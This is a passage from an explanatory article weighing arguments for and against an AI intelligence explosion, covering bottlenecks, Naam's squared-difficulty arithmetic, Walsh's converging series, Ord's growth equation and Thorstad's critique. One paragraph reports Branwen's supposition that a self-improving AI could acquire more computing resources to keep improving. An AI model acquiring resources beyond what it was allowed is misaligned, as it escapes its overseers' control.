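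This calculation assumes that research needs only researchers. Thorstad points out that if one-tenth of a process cannot become faster, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepts that people can speed up any kind of problem solving, but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Vinding adds in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even a million times as many software developers would soon run short of hardware and energy.

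Yudkowsky accepts that there are bottlenecks but thinks progress could still become much faster. If AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, he guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for computers. By Thorstad's reasoning, this would mean that thinking takes up about 98 per cent of research time. If it took up only half, the same brains would at most double the rate of progress. The share probably varies a good deal between fields, since some depend much more than others on slow experiments.

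### Naam's arithmetic

In 2014 Naam, one of the technologists whose complexity argument Branwen attacked, used arithmetic to argue against an intelligence explosion. He assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then handle a design problem twice as hard. Its successor would be about 1.41 (the square root of 2) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself. Naam concluded that this was not "escape velocity".

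The figure of 70 per cent depends on the unstated assumption that a team with an intelligence of 1 can build only a mind of 1, but in the example the team has just built a mind of 2. Naam's second post starts from the more consistent premise that an intelligence of 1 can create an intelligence of 2. A mind of 2 can then build one of about 2.83, because 2.83 squared is about 8, twice the difficulty that the team overcame. Each later generation improves by less, and intelligence levels off at 4.

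This version still assumes that every generation starts from scratch with the same computers and the same amount of time. If each AI can instead build on its predecessor's work, it has to supply only the extra effort:

| | A mind of 1 can build only 1 | A mind of 1 can build 2, from scratch | A mind of 1 can build 2, and each builds on the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3.16 |
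| Third AI | 1.19 | 3.36 | 4.41 |
| Fourth AI | 1.09 | 3.67 | 5.72 |
| Long run | falls to 1 | levels off at 4 | gains about 1.5 each time |

All three columns use the same squared difficulty, so the difficulty alone does not determine whether improvement stops.

Branwen objects that an AI could always copy itself, so it would never have to accept a less intelligent successor. His main objection is that Naam holds computing resources fixed. If the next improvement takes more computation, a capable AI can acquire more computers, much as humans came to control a large share of the energy available to life on Earth. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, doubling a mind's intelligence takes four times as much work. A mind already twice as capable supplies a factor of two, and twice as many computers would supply the other. Naam can fairly reply that computers take time and money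 to build, but then the obstacle is economic and has little to do with the nature of intelligence.

In Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the Singularity*, Naam says he completely believes that people could in principle create machines more intelligent than themselves. He thinks this is much harder and further away than enthusiasts do.

### Walsh's shrinking gains

Walsh argued that a machine might improve itself forever without getting very far. Suppose it starts at a level of 1, its first improvement adds 1/2, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Its level is then

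1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …,

which comes ever closer to 2 but never reaches it. The machine would never double its original intelligence.

The ceiling depends on the size of the first gain and how fast the gains shrink. If the first improvement added 10 and each later gain were still half the last, the machine would approach 21. If the gains were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, there would be no ceiling, although a million improvements would add only about 13. Walsh's series proves that endless improvement can have a limit, but it gives no reason to expect one at any particular level.

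Walsh also argued that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. In 2016, speech-recognition networks had not improved machine learning itself, and people had made every improvement to the algorithms. That has since changed. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, which found better circuits for chips and faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation neural networks perform constantly. AI can therefore help improve AI, but these examples don't show how long the improvements will continue.

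### Ord's equation

Ord sets out a common way to model self-improvement. If *A* is an AI's capability and *k* is a constant, its rate of improvement is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>.

The exponent *r* determines how much a gain in capability speeds up further progress. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and *r* is 1.5, the second takes about eight and a half months, and capability becomes infinite about 3.4 years after the start. Nobody expects capability to actually become infinite, but the equation might describe real progress for a while, until it reaches some limit.

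If *r* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With *r* at 0.5 and a first doubling of one year, the tenth takes about 23 years. These diminishing returns slow progress, but capability still grows without limit. Even *r* = 0 gives steady growth, roughly as in the last column of the table above. Ord warns that the lack of a ceiling comes from this simple equation, and that slightly more flexible ones easily produce a plateau.

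Recent models derive *r* from assumptions about research. They treat the AI workforce as the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of AI software, so better software means more researchers. When hardware is fixed, this gives

*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*,

where *λ* is smaller if researchers duplicate one another's work and *β* is larger if ideas quickly become harder to find. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.4, *r* is 1.3 and progress accelerates. If *β* is 0.9 instead, *r* is 0.8 and it slows. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes the same two possibilities for software as quicker and quicker doublings or a "fizzle".

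Ord points out that these models describe growth in efficiency and labour, not intelligence. In them, *A* measures how cheaply a company can run AI that matches people at research. An explosion would therefore produce a vast number of human-level researchers, and perhaps an ASI by results, but the models do not predict whether any of those researchers would think better than a person. Ord considers the models something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he notes that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. He adds that even with unlimited computing power, AI might remain weak at tasks where no program can judge the answers.

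The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, training a new model takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology can take decades. Ord expects automation to shorten these rounds until they reach some minimum length. Progress would speed up while the rounds were getting shorter, then continue exponentially at the new pace and finally level off.

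### Thorstad's critique and the height of the ceiling

Thorstad criticizes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim requires very strong evidence, and that rising research costs, bottlenecks and physical limits count against it. He also warns against projecting rapid growth far into the future. A well-known 1960 model that fitted past population growth predicted an infinite world population by 2026, but the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

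Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, exponential growth in computing has brought only steady gains in performance. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that shows exponential improvement.

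Ord raises a difficulty for this argument, because steady growth on one scale can be exponential on another. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points per decade multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten every decade. The time horizons of AI systems have also grown exponentially since Thorstad wrote, which seems to answer his challenge, but Ord notes that a longer horizon may only mean greater reliability. No scale of intelligence is clearly the right one, so it is hard to say whether intelligence itself has grown steadily or exponentially.

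Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion is fairly strong, especially against one that takes only days or weeks. It would be a much weaker argument against ASI, because a machine can reach a high level of intelligence slowly. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He also accepts that rising research costs may not seriously threaten progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

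Nobody knows whether outperforming tens of thousands of experts would take a small jump in intelligence or a very large one. To show that ASI is impossible, a sceptic would have to establish that intelligence has a limit below that level. Walsh's series and Naam's arithmetic both produce limits, but those limits depend on the numbers Walsh and Naam chose for their examples, not on anything known about minds.
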